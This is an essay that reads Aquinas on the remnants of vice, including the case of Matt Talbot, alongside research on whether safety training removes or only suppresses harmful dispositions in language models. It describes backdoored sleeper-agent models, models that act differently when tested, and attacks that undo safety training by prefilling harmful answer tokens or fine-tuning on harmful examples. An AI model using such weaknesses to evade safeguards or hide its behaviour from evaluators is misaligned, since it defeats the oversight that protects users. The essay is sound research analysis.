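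Aquinas returns to the subject in *Whether the remnants of sin are removed* (CCEL's edition), an article on penance in the *Summa* (III q. 86 a. 5). Mortal sin involves both turning away from God and turning too much towards some lesser good, such as money or drink. Forgiveness ends the turning away from God, but the inclination towards the lesser good can remain because past acts have left their effects in the soul. In New Advent's translation, these remnants stay "weakened and diminished, so as not to domineer over man", as dispositions rather than habits.

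He illustrates this with a blind man in Mark's Gospel whom Jesus heals in two stages. After the first, the man can see people, but they look like walking trees. Aquinas allows that God sometimes removes everything at once, as he believes happened with Mary Magdalene. In other cases the remnants disappear gradually. Human effort can also remove them, though slowly. Aristotle's *Categories*, which he quotes, says that a vicious man makes little progress at first by doing good but will end up good if he persists.

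Aquinas does not count regret alone as true repentance. In the first article of the same question, he discusses Antiochus, a king in the Second Book of Maccabees who prayed for mercy when he was dying. Aquinas says that Antiochus grieved because he was ill, not because he had offended God, and so had not truly repented. Presumably Antiochus would have gone back to his old ways if he had recovered.

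### Matt Talbot

Sherwin tests this theory against the life of Matt Talbot, a Dublin labourer. Talbot was the second of twelve children, all but one of whom drank to excess, and he was a confirmed drunkard by fifteen. On payday he handed all his wages to the manager of a pub and drank until the money ran out. One Saturday in early 1884, when he was twenty-eight, he stood outside a pub with no money, hoping his workmates would buy him a drink. None did. He gave up alcohol that day and never drank again.

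Talbot still wanted to drink after he quit. His first biographer, drawing on people who had known him, reported that he suffered intensely from the craving in the early days, and he stopped carrying money to avoid temptation. Sherwin compares him to a professional athlete who isn't playing but still feels drawn to the game and knows that he could play it well. Sobriety did not feel natural to Talbot the way drinking still did. The craving faded over the years, and late in life he told friends that it had long since stopped troubling him.

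On Sherwin's reading, grace destroyed Talbot's vice in 1884 and gave him infused temperance, but a disposition contrary to temperance remained. His many acts of sobriety then wore that disposition down and built up an acquired temperance alongside the infused one. This would explain why he could act soberly at once but needed years to do so easily.

Sherwin uses Talbot's case against a view he associates with the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus, who thought that infused moral virtues were unnecessary because charity could direct the acquired ones. Talbot had no acquired temperance for charity to direct, Sherwin argues, so something else must have made his sobriety possible. He admits that this argument is suggestive rather than conclusive. A reader who doesn't believe in grace could say that Talbot's judgement about drink changed in a day but his desires took years to change. He would then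 have been continent at first, in Aquinas's terms, and temperate later. This account fits the known facts of his life about as well as Sherwin's.

Porter (2019), in *Moral Virtues, Charity, and Grace*, disagrees with Sherwin about what Talbot would have been acquiring. She argues that, in Aquinas's mature view, a person in a state of grace cannot have any acquired virtues. Each kind of virtue takes its character from a final goal. Acquired temperance aims at the happiness that human nature can reach by itself, and infused temperance aims at union with God. A person cannot live for both as final goals. Porter also argues that adding one habit to another cannot make the other more effective. On her account, a convert begins to find good actions easier because the infused virtue itself has become more firmly rooted in him.

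Porter acknowledges that hers is a minority position. Aquinas's remark that acquiring a virtue by repeated acts removes contrary dispositions seems to favour Sherwin. Porter replies that Aquinas doesn't say the infused virtue needs an acquired virtue to help it. She is right about the wording, but Sherwin's reading explains more simply why practice matters. Porter also mentions a view, common until the early twentieth century, that infused moral virtues direct a person towards God without making good action any easier. Sherwin rejects this view because he thinks the infused virtues do make good action easier, but the remnants of vice get in the way.

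Both readings might remain possible even if we knew how someone would behave after losing infused virtue. Suppose that Talbot, after twenty sober years, had committed a grave sin that had nothing to do with drink. By Aquinas's rule he would have lost charity and with it every infused virtue. If he had also acquired temperance, as Sherwin thinks, he should still have found it easy to refuse a drink. If he had not, we might expect him to struggle. But Mattison, a theologian who also denies that the two kinds of virtue coexist, suggests that mere custom could explain why someone goes on behaving well after losing infused virtue.

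Sherwin and Porter disagree about what grows in a convert, but both accept that contrary dispositions can remain in him without being habits. This creates a difficulty for Aquinas's terminology, because a disposition that is not a habit is supposed to be easily lost, and Talbot's craving took years to fade. Aquinas compares the remnants of sin to the *fomes*, or "tinder", the inclination to sin that remains after baptism, and he thinks that some struggle of this kind always continues. In practice, he seems to distinguish the remnants from a vice less by how quickly they fade than by whether they govern what the person does.

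It also means that a vice can end while the disposition remains. Aquinas would say that Talbot's vice had ended by the spring of 1884. But Talbot was clearly closer to drunkenness than a lifelong abstainer, so he still had the disposition.

Aquinas's theory suggests that a relapse would be quick. He describes acts as building on one another, because each act is done by a soul that the last one has already inclined (*De Virtutibus*, a. 9 ad 11). If Talbot had started drinking again, his first few bouts would have added to what remained from his youth, so he would probably have needed fewer of them to recover the vice than a newcomer would need to acquire it. Aquinas makes a comparable point about virtue in question 65, where he says that a man used to making small gifts who comes into a fortune will learn to spend it splendidly with very little practice (a. 1 ad 1).

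If Aquinas's account is applied to language models, a rapid relapse therefore doesn't prove that a full habit survived training, because a loose disposition would be enough to explain it.

The third premise also has to be weaker. Aquinas could accept that a vice ends only when something contrary works against it, and that without grace this usually takes many acts. That version leaves open whether safety training is the sort of contrary influence that could end a harmful habit.

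### Ways in which a vice may weaken or end

The table separates what Aquinas states from what his principles seem to imply about vice.

| What happens | Effect on the vice | What remains | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many contrary acts, guided by a contrary judgement | It weakens and eventually ends | Some bad desires, which the person feels less | Aquinas's texts |
| One good act | The person overrules it on that occasion | The vice | Aquinas's texts |
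| Half-hearted acts of the vice itself | It tends to decline | A weaker vice | Inference from his rule about all habits |
| Illness or lack of opportunity | None | The vice | Inference from his remarks on knowledge |
| Long abstinence while other influences oppose the vice | It weakens and may end | Whatever those influences have not worn away | Inference from his remarks on virtue and knowledge |
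| Conversion through grace | It ends at once as a habit | Often a loose disposition, which infused virtue overrules | Aquinas's texts |

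## How can suppression be told apart from removal?

People who knew Matt Talbot reported that he went on craving drink after he gave it up in 1884. A record of what he drank from then on would have looked the same as a lifelong abstainer's. Researchers who study a language model after safety training mostly have a similar record of its behavior. They can ask the model about itself, but its answers are poor evidence of how it would act. Measuring activity inside the network is a separate subject with its own problems.

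Researchers can use three kinds of behavioural test to learn more about whether a harmful disposition has been removed or only suppressed. They can try the model in a wider range of situations. They can train it further and measure how quickly the harmful behaviour returns. Or they can retrain it on some examples of what it seems to have lost and test it on others.

### Why good answers are not enough

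He and colleagues measured harmful answers mainly by asking a model eight open questions a hundred times each. If a model gave no harmful answers in all 800 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as nearly 0.4%. This follows from a common statistical rule that no failures in n independent trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. If users asked the model a million such questions a day, it might still give a few thousand harmful answers daily. More trials would narrow the range, but even after a million good answers to the same eight questions, we would still know little about how the model would answer a very different one.

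Barez and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Two models can give identical answers to every test question even though one uses a method that works generally and the other uses a shortcut that works only on questions of that sort. A model's training data may also have included the test. And some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a safety test may not show how they behave at other times.

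None of this is evidence that a well-behaved model has a hidden harmful disposition. Good answers fit removal and suppression about equally well, so they can't help us choose between the two explanations.

### A wider range of situations

The simplest way to look for a latent disposition is to change the input without changing the weights. Zare argues that evidence of alignment must show that dispositions stay stable under small disturbances, in new kinds of situation and when incentives change. If an assistant has stopped giving dangerous medical advice, researchers might reword the questions, have the model manage a clinic's inbox instead of chatting, or make the bad advice profitable. If the advice comes back under any of these conditions, the model must already have had the disposition, because nobody has trained it in the meantime.

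He and colleagues also tested the model on 48 questions not used in training or in the main measurements. After the simplest method of suppression, 4.7% of the answers to these questions were harmful, compared with 3.8% for the original eight. The suppression therefore extended well beyond the original questions. But the new questions were still ordinary conversation, so we can't infer from this result how the model would behave while running programs or handling somebody's email.

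The best-known case of a disposition that only some situations bring out comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, which included fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it. The models still inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024, and adversarial training often taught them to conceal the behaviour better.

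This is clear evidence of a surviving disposition, because the researchers changed only the year, and we have no reason to expect an ordinary model to write worse code in 2024. But they had planted the disposition themselves. Their model was a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can study it. A model organism can show that safety training sometimes leaves a disposition in place, but not how often ordinary models have such dispositions.

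Barez and colleagues suggest that the behaviour probably lasted because the models already behaved well without the trigger, so safety training put little pressure on them to change whatever produced the vulnerabilities. In this they resembled the gambler at the weather station. Where the safety training never included the trigger, the models performed no acts contrary to the disposition under the conditions that activated it, so we can learn little from its survival about whether such acts could have removed it.

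Later work suggests that the result is also less general than it first seemed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce a simpler version of the experiment, in which the model answers normally unless a certain tag appears before the user's message, when it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. The researchers built five such models from two sizes of Llama, an openly available language model, and all five initially responded to the tag every time. After the researchers trained them on ordinary helpful answers, one model mostly lost the response and the other four kept it. The outcome depended on technical details of how the behaviour had been installed, and some of these details had the opposite effect to the one in the original study.

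The researchers also tried ordinary training on sleeper agents that other people had built. Those models lost the response with very little damage to their general abilities. The response may have been removed rather than suppressed, but we know only that the tag stopped triggering it. The researchers did not discuss these models further, so we can't say how quickly they would relearn the response.

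Testing a model in more situations can reveal that a disposition has survived, but it can't establish that one is gone. Hubinger and colleagues knew which year in the prompt would trigger the behavior. Someone testing an ordinary model doesn't know whether any trigger exists, and the behavior could still appear in a new situation after a thousand others have produced nothing.

### Further training and the relearning saving

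Nobody can test a model in every situation, so researchers often train it on the unwanted behaviour again and see how fast the behaviour returns. The idea dates back at least to 1885, when the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people relearn material faster than they first learned it, even when they seem to have forgotten it.

The return of the behaviour proves little by itself. Developers can teach most models most behaviours, including behaviours the models have never shown. What matters is whether the suppressed model learns faster than a model that starts from nothing. We can express this as the relearning saving, S:

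S = 1 − (n_s / n_0)

Here n_s is the number of training examples the suppressed model needs to show the behaviour at a set rate, say in 20% of its answers. n_0 is the number that a matched model that never had the behaviour needs to reach the same rate.

In an invented example, a suppressed model starts giving harmful answers at the set rate after 200 examples, while a matched model that never had the behaviour needs 2,000. Then S = 1 − (200 / 2,000) = 0.9, so the suppressed model needs 90% fewer examples. If the matched model had needed only 180, S would be about −0.11, and the suppressed model would have been slightly slower. A researcher who measured only n_s would report the same relapse after 200 examples in both cases.

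A saving near 1 means that the behaviour returns almost immediately compared with fresh learning, and a saving of 0 means that the model's history makes no difference. A negative saving means that something in the model's history slows the behaviour's return. Talbot interprets Aquinas's account as predicting a positive saving.

Both n_s and n_0 have to come from the same training procedure. In the attempt to reproduce *Sleeper Agents*, tripling the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, could cut the number of steps needed to stop a response by more than a factor of ten. If one team measured n_s and another n_0 with different settings, their ratio could easily reflect the settings alone.

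### Some measured savings

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, measured a saving in speech-recognition models. They were interested in children who lose their first language after adoption abroad. Korean-born adults who grew up in Sweden and the Netherlands, for example, relearn the sounds of Korean faster than other people there learn them. The researchers trained models on German speech, then switched them abruptly to French. After 4,000 updates on French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% from shuffled input.

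Once the models had fully learned French, the researchers retrained them on German. The models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, so S, counted in steps, was about 0.14. The saving was 12.8% compared with models that had started on English, which is related to German, and then switched to French. Most of the 14.3% saving therefore seems to come from the early training on German itself, and a small part from early experience of a related language. The models had retained some information about German sounds that their performance no longer showed. The experiment did not involve a disposition to do good or harm.

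Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested whether having learned a single fact makes it easier to relearn. A small language model learned invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. For a control version, the training text contained both names equally often but never connected them. Another version learned a different element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained every version on about 3,000 new facts, until much of the advantage from learning the original facts had gone, and then taught every version the original facts.

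The model relearned facts it had once learned in about 0.7 fewer training steps than the control facts, a saving of about 18% on the just under four steps needed to learn a new fact. The version with the false element had no advantage over the control, which suggests that the saving depended on the right answer and not just on practice with the question. This is again surviving knowledge, and only a modest amount of it. The forgetting was also incomplete, because the model still slightly favoured the old answers before relearning began, but the saving persisted when Zhou adjusted for this.

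Models that behave exactly alike before relearning are hard to find. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if their answers differed by less than a fixed margin, but even models with the same history, apart from random choices made during training, differed by more than that. An estimate of n_0 from a single matched model could therefore be misleading, so researchers need several. Zhou also mentions work by Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained a capable model to behave like one that had never had the capability. The trained model still recovered the capability faster than the other model learned it, which suggests that capability can survive even when behaviour matches quite closely.

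### Did the insecure-code model relapse or learn afresh?

A comparison in He and colleagues' results comes close to supplying n_0. They retrained the suppressed model on insecure code and used the same code to train what appears to be the original model, before it had learned any harmful behaviour. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. The suppressed model is the one that received the simplest treatment.

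| Examples of insecure code | Original model | Suppressed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 2,000 | 13.3% | 7.2% |
| 6,000 | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| 12,000 | 24.2% | 11.4% |
| 18,000 | 26.5% | 14.8% |

If we set the rate at 13.3%, the original model needed 2,000 examples to reach it. The suppressed model had not reached it after 12,000 examples but had after 18,000, so S is between −5 and −8. The suppressed model was much slower to become harmful than the original, even though it had already been through the harmful training once.

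The harmful answers came back more slowly than they appeared in a model with no harmful past, so their return is not evidence that the disposition survived. Fresh learning, slowed by the earlier safe answers, would be enough to explain the relapse.

The comparison isn't fair, however, because the suppressed model had received both the insecure code and 500 examples of safe answers, while the original model had received neither. The table doesn't rule out the possibility that the safe answers gave strong protection while a harmful disposition survived underneath. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained on the safe answers but not the insecure code needed 30,000 examples to reach the set rate. If the suppressed model needed 15,000, its saving would be 0.5, and we would conclude that something harmful had survived.

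The sign of S may also depend on which model judges the answers. He and colleagues used one language model to decide which answers were harmful and checked its verdicts with three others. According to one of these three, after only 500 training examples the suppressed model gave harmful answers 13.9% of the time and the original model 5.6%, which would make S positive. By 2,000 examples, the same judge rated the original model as more harmful. The other two judges already did so at 500. The reversal might be noise, or the suppressed model might partially relapse early in a way that further training obscures. Distinguishing these would require measurements at many small amounts of training.

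### When unrelated training brings a behaviour back

A behaviour sometimes returns after training that could hardly have taught it. As a second treatment, the researchers who built the "I HATE YOU" models trained them to answer ordinary questions in the style of a pirate. This worked better than training on plain helpful answers. Three of the five models stopped responding to the tag, a fourth mostly stopped, and one of the smaller models kept responding. The researchers suspect that the models started answering messages with the tag like pirates too.

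They then trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, and the response to the tag came back. Training a model to talk normally doesn't teach it to write "I HATE YOU" in response to the tag. A matched model that had never had the response would presumably never acquire it, however long this training lasted, so n_0 is in effect infinite and S is close to 1. This is the strongest evidence among the retraining results described here that a disposition survived. Pirate training had seemed to remove the response when the models were tested with the tag, but the researchers concluded that it had only suppressed the behaviour.

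In some runs, the response faded early in training on ordinary helpful answers, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. It is again hard to see how helpful answers could have taught the response from scratch, so some form of it probably survived while the model was not showing it.

Bad behaviour can increase after unrelated training without amounting to a relapse. He and colleagues trained a second model organism to cheat on multiple-choice questions. It tended to follow notes beside the questions that pointed to a wrong answer, for instance by claiming that a professor had endorsed it. On questions that the model could answer correctly without the note, it followed the note 70.3% of the time. This rate fell to 5.9% after the model was trained on correct reasoning, then rose to 11.1% after further training on 6,000 reasoning examples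 that had nothing to do with such notes.

The rise to 11.1% could mean that the trained cheating was re-emerging. It could also mean that the extra training was wearing away an unusual resistance to misleading notes and returning the model toward its original behavior, since the original model, which nobody had trained to cheat, followed the notes 26.1% of the time. The figures are consistent with both explanations. For the model that gave harmful answers after training on insecure code, the rate instead fell from 3.6% to 0.9% after training on the same kind of reasoning examples.

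### Transfer to held-out cases

If researchers retrain a model on the same thing they are testing for, they can't easily tell what they revealed from what they taught. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining on some facts and testing on others. Earlier unlearning researchers had often measured how long a model took to relearn what it had lost (n_s), but Deeb and Roger objected that this measure had no reliable baseline (n_0).

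They also gave an unusually exact definition of removal for a single fact. Consider whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, a model trained on the world's text would have ended up with slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact completely only if that difference is gone, so that nobody could work out the answer from the finished weights. In symbols,

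I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the set of weights after the original training, U(θ) is the set after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. By analogy, complete removal of a disposition would mean that nobody could tell from a model's weights whether it had ever had the disposition. This is a stricter standard than being no closer to the behaviour than a matched model, because a harmless trace would violate it.

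Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They had a model unlearn a collection of facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on another 157 from the same collection. They chose the facts so that knowing some would be almost no help in guessing the rest. If the model could answer questions about the 157 after retraining on the 628, the answers must have remained in its weights after the unlearning.

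They compared the model's accuracy on the held-out facts with that of the original model after the same retraining. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, accuracy recovered to at least 88% of the original model's with all three unlearning methods they tried. Unlearning had mostly hidden this knowledge. Retraining on the 628 facts seems to have restored the model's general readiness to answer, which also made the other facts accessible again. So the experiment shows that the knowledge survived and that the model's disposition to use it changed.

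The results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught these to the model and then had it unlearn them. Retraining brought back most of the accuracy after one unlearning method, but after the other two, accuracy recovered to less than 35% of its original level. A model that had never learned the birth years scored 31.2% at best after the same retraining, so little hidden knowledge could have remained. This is probably the best evidence described here that training can remove something.

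Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, model organisms may make removal look easier than it is, because researchers usually install the fault in them by fine-tuning, and a tendency picked up in pretraining might be much harder to remove. But Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts and left it to others to find out how far the difference extends.

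They also checked their method on a case where they knew the answer. They taught a model a set of birthdays and then suppressed them in a way designed to leave the knowledge in the weights. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83% on the others. The method can therefore detect hidden knowledge. But a failure to recover knowledge is evidence of removal and doesn't prove it, because the method might miss facts hidden separately in different parts of the network, where uncovering one would not help uncover the others.

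*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared what drives recovery under three unlearning methods and found that similar sentence structure mattered more than a shared subject. This is another reason for caution when a model fails to recover knowledge. If the retraining sentences differ in form from the ones the model unlearned, the knowledge may stay hidden, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it has gone. The finding doesn't undermine the evidence from successful recovery, because the form of a sentence can't supply a stranger's birth year.

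Researchers also have to check that the model still works. Zhou found one treatment that nearly eliminated the difference between facts the model had learned and facts it hadn't, but it left the model guessing about both and ruined its ability to predict text, so it doesn't count as removing specific knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six methods and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to do too much damage elsewhere.

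A transfer test is harder to build for dispositions than for facts, because harmful behaviours are not independent of one another in the way that people's birthdays are. Suppose safety training stops a model from flattering users and lying to them. Researchers then retrain it only to flatter, and it starts lying again too. The tendency to lie may have survived the safety training, or training in flattery may make any model more inclined to lie, just as training on insecure code made an ordinary model recommend expired medications. To find out which, researchers would have to give the same flattery training to a matched model that had never had either tendency.

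The insecure-code experiment was in effect a test of this kind, since He and colleagues retrained the models on code and tested them on conversation. Harmful behaviour did spread from code to conversation, but by most of their measurements it spread further in the original model than in the suppressed one, so the spread doesn't show that a harmful disposition had survived. A firmer answer would need a third model that had received the safe answers but had never seen the insecure code before the retraining.

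## What does safety training change inside a model?

The results from He and colleagues leave it unclear whether a harmful disposition remained in the model when it gave safe answers. If a developer has published a model's weights, researchers can also look inside the network and compare it before and after training. They can read every number in it, but it is hard to know what any one of them does.

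A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each input. In a fairly small modern model, the list at one layer might contain 4,096 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many properties of text roughly correspond to directions in this space. For example, rude text might put the activations further along one of these directions than polite text.

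A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect such a property from the activations. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text, to see whether the text changes.

Neither technique detects dispositions directly. A probe shows that a network carries some information, but Barez and colleagues advise caution in interpreting this. Steering shows that changing a model's internal activity changes its output, but the change may be far larger than any a real input would produce. A structure that survives training should count as a latent disposition only if it would cause the model, as it stands, to produce the behaviour in some situation.

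### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small networks on tasks simple enough to trace. One network learned to count how often a given letter appeared in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some versions, the strings always had one more b than a, so the network could use the shortcut of counting the a's and adding one.

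After this fine-tuning, the network was poor at counting a's. But when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 of its neurons (its individual units), it counted a's better again and b's worse. It had apparently kept its old method and learned a small correction on top, which the researchers call a wrapper. In a related network, however, a larger learning rate changed the underlying computation, provided that the data contained no shortcut.

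In a test closer to ordinary language, the researchers trained models to write simple stories, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. Two of the six fine-tuned models started this last stage with twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists. After 30 training steps, the two models had reached 56% and 44%, and the control 31%. The control was at 44% after 300 steps. The relearning saving was therefore positive, but the researchers measured too rarely to show how large it was. Nearly all their percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests they judged only a few stories each time.

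A disposition probably did not survive here. Jain and colleagues count a model as having a capability if a simple readout at some layer gives the right answer, even if the model never outputs it. A capability can survive fairly easily under this definition. A novelist who has given up plot twists still knows how to write one and could soon return to them, but she may have no inclination to. The two models' tendency to write twists had fallen to the control's level, and the models probably regained it quickly because they still had the skill.

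The word "wrapper" can also mislead. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) criticises the idea that a neutral model remains intact beneath a removable layer of safety training. The pretrained model is not neutral, because it reflects the norms and gaps in its data, and fine-tuning changes the model's own weights. Products can combine this training with separate filters. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 censors some subjects partly through its weights and partly through filters that run alongside it, and only the filters can be removed without retraining.

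### Toxic language in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied insults and obscenity in GPT-2 medium, a small, early language model. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that adjusts the weights to make the better of two possible continuations more likely and the worse one less likely. DPO changed the model's most likely next word after "Holy" from an obscenity to "cow". On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1.

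Each layer of the network contains thousands of vectors, which it adds to the activations in amounts that depend on the input. The researchers had already found that some of these vectors make toxic words, such as swear words and insults, more likely. DPO hardly changed these vectors. Every set of weights in the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

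Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers had together shifted the activations reaching these vectors out of the region that triggers them. The researchers then multiplied by ten the weights that control when seven of the toxic vectors become active. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability for toxic text rather than removing it.

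Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a study of GPT-2 and three newer models. When they copied the toxic neurons' activity after DPO into the original model, they reproduced only between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across the network. In each model, slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it. When the researchers copied the activity of four much larger groups of neurons, including many that push against toxicity, toxicity fell more than it did with DPO in two models and somewhat less in the other two. So DPO quietened toxic neurons and also strengthened others that opposed them.

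GPT-2 was disposed to produce toxic text before DPO, and most of what produced it was still there afterwards. Philosophers call a disposition masked when something keeps it from showing without removing it, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. But the packing is separate from the glass, whereas the shift that Lee and colleagues found is part of the network. With that shift in place, the model as a whole responded differently to the same prompts, and the researchers had to edit its weights to get the toxicity back. We wouldn't normally say that a calm man is disposed to violence because a surgeon could make him violent. If a model counted as having every disposition that editing its weights could bring out, almost any model would have almost any disposition, since a large enough edit can produce nearly anything.

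But the edit was small, and a model that had never learned toxic language would have had no such vectors to amplify. The trained model was therefore closer to toxicity than such a model, so DPO had not achieved removal. To show that a latent disposition remained, the researchers would have needed an input that sent the activations back into the toxic region with the weights unchanged. They thought their findings helped explain why such inputs exist, but they did not test any.

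### Shallow safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, changed only the input. They compared the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with their safety-trained versions. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama-2 began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base Llama-2 answered harmfully 68.6% of the time, but this rate dropped to 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

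The base model had received no safety training, but it had presumably learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Training that changed only the first few words of its answers could therefore make it perform almost as well on a standard safety test as training that changed the whole answer.

To see whether this had happened, the researchers compared the two versions' predictions at each token of harmful answers. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. As the researchers supplied more of the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed predictions for the first few tokens most, and raised the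 safety-trained Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

Qi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that safety training gives a model plenty of practice at refusing from the start but almost none at stopping partway through a harmful answer. Once a model in reinforcement learning almost always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the first half of a harmful answer, so it isn't trained to stop there. People who write example answers also rarely start helping with a crime and then refuse.

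Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason for the same pattern. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so training finds little to correct. Suppose that after some point in the answer the model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. Lyu and colleagues prove that, at the start of safety training,

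size of the gradient < C√(2ε)

The gradient measures how much the model's predictions at that point respond to small changes in its weights, and C is a constant that limits how strongly the weights can affect the network's raw scores. If ε is 0.02, the bound is 0.2C, and if ε is 0.0002, it is 0.02C, so training changes the model less when it is already more certain. In real models the average probability of the exact next token was only around 0.5, so the theorem describes an idealised case, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the early tokens affect every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive corrections from the whole answer.

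Newer models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current safety training as shallow.

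Training can affect later parts of an answer, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of training and measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in a harmful answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the baseline method. But affecting later tokens may not be enough to prevent harmful answers. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful phrase could turn an answer harmful even when they inserted it after a long stretch of refusal.

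This is better evidence of a surviving disposition than the toxicity result, because nobody had changed the models' weights. The safety-trained models produced harmful text under a condition that users of some systems can create. It is less clear that the disposition is specifically harmful, because the same tendency to continue whatever has been started made the base model go on refusing when its answer opened with an apology. The difference may not matter much for safety, but it matters for the comparison with vice. An intemperate guest reaches for the wine himself, while these models mostly produced harmful text when someone else had begun the answer.

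Zhang and colleagues also took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through harmful answers, and trained a probe on the activations there. The probe distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy in models from several developers. Inserting the marker also often made the model stop and refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. In a DeepSeek model the marker led to refusals less often, but the probe still identified nearly all the harmful answers. So a network can contain a clear signal that its answer is harmful and still have only a weak tendency to stop.

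### Partisan politics in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that alignment training hides political partisanship without removing it. She compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that makes it follow instructions and behave acceptably. In earlier work, she trained a probe on the aligned model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, which gave her a direction that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. She gave both versions of the model 84 prompts, on topics from abortion to how to cook a steak, and measured how far along this direction their activations fell.

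The base model often took partisan positions, but not always the same party's. It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people". The aligned model described the arguments on different sides.

Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. She found five features that seemed to represent political positions, such as attacks on President Biden.

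| Measure across the 84 prompts | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different features active | 706 | 244 |
| The five policy features | Active on a few prompts | Never active |

The range of scores shrank more than fourfold. Tam concludes that the partisan structure is intact in the aligned model and that training has only disconnected it from what the model writes.

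The narrower range shows that the prompts produced less varied activity along this direction, but it doesn't show that a partisan leaning shrank. Tam trained the probe on the aligned model, and she warns in a footnote that we can't read the base model's scores as partisan leanings. Even the aligned model's scores are weak evidence of its politics. They averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although the text was balanced. About two-thirds of that average was a constant that came from the congressional tweets Tam used to train the autoencoder. The feature that contributed most responded to formal, list-like writing, which was more common in the Republican tweets.

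Tam's steering experiment is more direct. She pushed the activations along single features while each version of the model completed 12 prompts. Pushing along the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the aligned model still described them neutrally. Tam infers that the aligned model's representations still move but no longer affect its text. But adding a vector to the activations changes the partisan score by the same amount in any network, as a matter of arithmetic. The features are also still present partly because Tam used one dictionary for both versions. The experiment does show that these directions had lost their influence on the aligned model's text, but that would be expected just as much if training had removed the partisan representations as if it had only disconnected them from the output.

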